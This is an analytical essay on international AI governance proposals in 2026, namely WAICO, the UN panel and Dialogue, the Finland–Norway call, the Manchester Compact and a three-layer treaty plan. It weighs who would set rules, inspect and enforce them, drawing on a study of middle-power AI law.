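China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. The full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙,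 2026).

A Council of members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC gives no voting rule for the Council. The rule will matter a good deal because majority voting might let the Council act against a reluctant member, which it could hardly do if decisions had to be unanimous.

WAICO has announced mostly practical help. It plans to train people, support joint research, match countries that need AI tools with suppliers, encourage open-source projects and back the UN's efforts. None of this involves testing a frontier model, inspecting a data centre or penalising a developer. Unlike the network of AI institutes, WAICO has a treaty and a secretariat, but it is still an ordinary intergovernmental organisation at the loose end of the scale.

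The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) raises the possibility that WAICO will produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, and asks how UN negotiators could then leave its work out of a global agreement on AI. WAICO's influence would then come from already having a text when negotiators started drafting the agreement.

In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026) notes that Japan, South Korea, Australia and India also stayed out. In his view, China works within existing organisations where it can gain influence, such as the World Health Organization, and builds parallel ones where Western countries refuse to give up their leading positions, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain, Germany and France joined that bank as founding members although the United States had urged its allies to stay away, but WAICO has attracted no comparable group.

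### The UN's panel and its yearly meeting

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by resolution, both limited to civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and publish a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

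The General Assembly appointed the forty experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A majority can overrule a great power in the Assembly, unlike in the Security Council, but the panel has no power over the United States. It cannot demand to see an unreleased model. Its experts must rely on published research and whatever developers and governments choose to share, so they are likely to learn about a new danger later than the institutes that test models.

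The panel's findings may still carry weight where a British or American institute's would not, because no single government chose its members. The Dialogue is also closer than the other proposals to what Archibugi and Held wanted, because people outside government can speak there. However, nobody elected those people, and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone.

### What the September call asks for

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published an appeal, reproduced in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The published list has 22 names, from twenty countries and the European Commission. It includes the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India or Brazil. Other leaders can still sign. Komaitis, in a reply that argues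 for a network instead of a new institution, counts more than thirty countries, which suggests that some have done so.

The call has three points, each addressed to a different group. In the first, the leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can make such testing mandatory, because a company can always drop a requirement it sets for itself. Most of the governments that signed have not required it.

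Under the second point, governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluators. This design is confederal because each regulator keeps its own powers.

In the third, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution". It should be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This moves towards the single authority, but each verb leaves room for a much weaker body:

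- An institution could set standards that bind its members, as a federal authority would, or recommend them, as the Basel Committee does.
- To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors into data centres. It could also mean publishing a method for national inspectors to use.
- To convene states is to hold a meeting, and nothing in the call obliges the states to do anything once they have met.

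Suppose a British or Singaporean institute finds that a new model can take over a power grid without human help, a capability above an agreed threshold. The institution holds a meeting, where the developer's home government says it is satisfied with the developer's precautions. The nuclear agency's Board could then vote on a breach in its own field and report it to the Security Council, but the call does not settle who would decide that someone had broken a rule, or what would follow.

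The institution in the call's third point could not work without the regulators in the second, so the two designs are not really alternatives. Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows that it has crossed a threshold, and the national institutes now do this. An institution that added only standards and meetings would be a secretariat for their network. That could be useful, since the network has none, but the institution would have no authority over the states. The leaders presumably left the matter open so that twenty governments could sign without agreeing on it.

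### Manchester and the G20

Britain did not sign the September call but has since announced its own plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

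The Compact's main advantage is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the Compact. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the G20 has no inspectors. It can, however, found a body quickly without a treaty, as it did with the Financial Stability Board in 2009. A Compact that created something like the "technology stability" body Carney has proposed would have a more lasting effect than a declaration.

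The meaning of "independent checks" will be important in the negotiations. The phrase could refer to an auditor hired by the company, a national institute with a legal right to test, or a team that includes foreign inspectors.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. Britain and the United States took the opposite approach to bank capital in 1987, when they announced their own standard before there was a wider agreement. If Britain goes to the G20 without its own AI law, it can offer expertise and a good institute, but it cannot say that unsafe models are already losing British customers.

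### A binding core for extreme risks

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, is the proposal that most openly mixes the two designs. It divides AI governance by subject into three layers. The first is a narrow treaty on the loss of human control over frontier systems and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The second is voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared test methods and a common format for incident reports. The third covers everything else, including rules on content, data and industrial policy, and is left to each state.

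The treaty would apply only to models whose training computation exceeds a threshold somewhere between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and whose abilities are well beyond the previous state of the art. That threshold is ten to a hundred times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The UN's scientific panel would review it at fixed intervals, which would need to be short. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then after two years a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the treaty would not cover it until someone lowered the threshold.

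Stauffacher bases his model on banking regulation. He writes that after 2008, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and left other banking rules to each country. His account is not quite right, because Basel I already covered all internationally active banks, and no Basel standard binds a bank until its own country adopts it. The precedent supports a core that covers few developers, but it is weak evidence of whether states would accept a binding core.

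Stauffacher is more persuasive on why most countries would join. Most have no frontier developers to restrain, so a treaty on extreme risks would give them only protection, and it might look like an attempt to keep the technology in a few hands. He would therefore combine the limits with help in adapting open models, shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar exchange by promising peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up weapons, and he concedes that many developing countries think the promise was poorly kept. Supporting open models could also work against the AI treaty's purpose, since nobody can recall a model once it is openly released. This problem is small for a model like Apertus but would be large if countries expected open access to models near the threshold.

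"Binding" here means that states would owe one another a duty under international law. Stauffacher says who would review the threshold but not who would inspect data centres or punish a breach, so the core could be no more federal than the nuclear treaty it resembles.

| Question | WAICO | UN panel and Dialogue | September call | Manchester Compact | Three-layer plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | A Council of members, so far for cooperation and not for limits on AI | Nobody; experts assess and participants discuss | Governments, with a possible institution to set standards | G20 governments, by consensus | States by treaty for extreme risks, each state for the rest |
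| Who inspects? | Nobody, on its announced functions | Nobody | Independent evaluators; the institution would "enable verification" | Not settled; the plan includes "independent checks" | Not assigned |
| Who decides on breach? | Nobody | Nobody | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Who imposes the cost? | Nobody | Nobody | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Can a member leave? | Probably, as treaties that found organisations usually allow it | A state can stay away from the Dialogue | Yes, the signatories took on no legal duty | Probably, as G20 commitments have no legal force | It would depend on the treaty |

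### What the middle powers could bring

If none of these bodies can penalise a developer, any penalties must come from members' own laws. Most of the governments behind the September call have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) shows how much law such countries have. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that has influence over how people use AI but where no company has trained a frontier model, meaning one trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. France and Canada are close cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but below that threshold.

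The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills as they stood on 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision separately. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where a country had no rule, they recorded its absence as a finding, so that missing data would not be mistaken for the absence of a rule. Local experts helped check the results.

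*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. Only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, because legislators wrote them for other purposes. Rules against misusing a system are nearly four times as common as rules against a system having a dangerous ability. A regulator that has only misuse rules must usually wait until someone has done harm before it can act.

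The most important result for the September call is that, outside the European Union, none of the twenty makes evaluation a legal duty for model developers, and almost every testing body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Counting provisions gives a minor guideline as much weight as a major statute, but this does not affect the finding that no such duty exists outside the Union.

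Kenya, which signed the call, and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, while Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries. The researchers argue that governments can close gaps at home before they agree internationally on which abilities to prohibit. Anton Leicht, a critic whose work they discuss, thinks that middle powers never had much influence over frontier developers and should govern the use of AI instead. The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to, because rules about use can also affect developers. For example, if hospitals may buy only models with independent test results, developers who want to sell to them must submit to testing.

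### Many bodies and no hierarchy

A regime complex is a set of overlapping bodies that deal with one subject, with none ranking above the rest. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the institutions that deal with plant genes. A new variety of rice could fall under separate agreements on patents, farming and biodiversity, and no court had the job of reconciling them.

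*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johannes Geith and two colleagues coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe, and little division of labour. The recent proposals also overlap. Within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, the September call, the Paris declaration and the plan for a Manchester Compact all addressed incident reporting without defining an incident.

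Guey and colleagues compared fifteen bodies and agreements in more detail. They scored each one's emphasis on five themes, then subtracted the scores for rights and safety from those for sovereignty, development and openness. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the network of AI institutes −1, the UN's two bodies zero and WAICO +2. None of the eight Western bodies made development a central aim, whereas six of the other seven did. The scores depend on the researchers' reading of the texts, but changing a few judgments would not remove this contrast.

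Guey and colleagues finished their paper in June, before the signing in Shanghai, and correctly predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which asks its members to share democratic values. Only three of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, had joined the partnership. This supports their view that a second centre is forming, but some countries take part in both camps. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and signed the September call, and Kenya is also in the network of AI institutes. Kenyan officials could bring the network's test methods to WAICO, where Chinese officials would see them.

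Overlap between bodies is useful while nobody knows which rules will work. One body can try something that another has rejected, and a refusal in one body does not stop work in the others. China is outside the testing network but inside the G20, and the UN's panel went ahead without American support. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper drawing on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, recommends cooperating on specific subjects instead of waiting for agreement on broad principles, and separate bodies suit that approach.

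Having many bodies does not guarantee that they will try different approaches. A study by Gomez and others, which the middle-power researchers cite, found the same gaps in California's law and the EU's AI Act. Neither requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The middle-power researchers then found these gaps across the middle powers. If countries all leave out the same measures, none can learn from another's experience with them.

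The main objection to overlapping bodies is that states will choose the least demanding one, though they sometimes choose a stricter one. In the 1980s the United States was unhappy with the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries were in the majority, and moved the subject into world trade talks. There it could offer access to its market in return for stricter patents, and the resulting 1994 agreement bound every member of the new World Trade Organization. The United States chose a strong forum because it wanted strong rules for other countries, whereas the two leading AI powers would be choosing rules for their own developers and so have more reason to prefer a body without inspectors. Overlap also strains small countries, because a ministry with three AI officials cannot send them to every meeting.

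How much harm overlapping bodies do depends on the task. If two bodies both collect warnings about dangerous models, the worst result is some duplicated work, and one may receive a warning that the other misses. Overlap does more harm in enforcement, because a government that refuses inspections can claim to be cooperating if it belongs to a body that doesn't require them. Other governments can reject that claim and make access to their markets depend on a particular test result or right to inspect, whichever organisation the developer's home country has joined.
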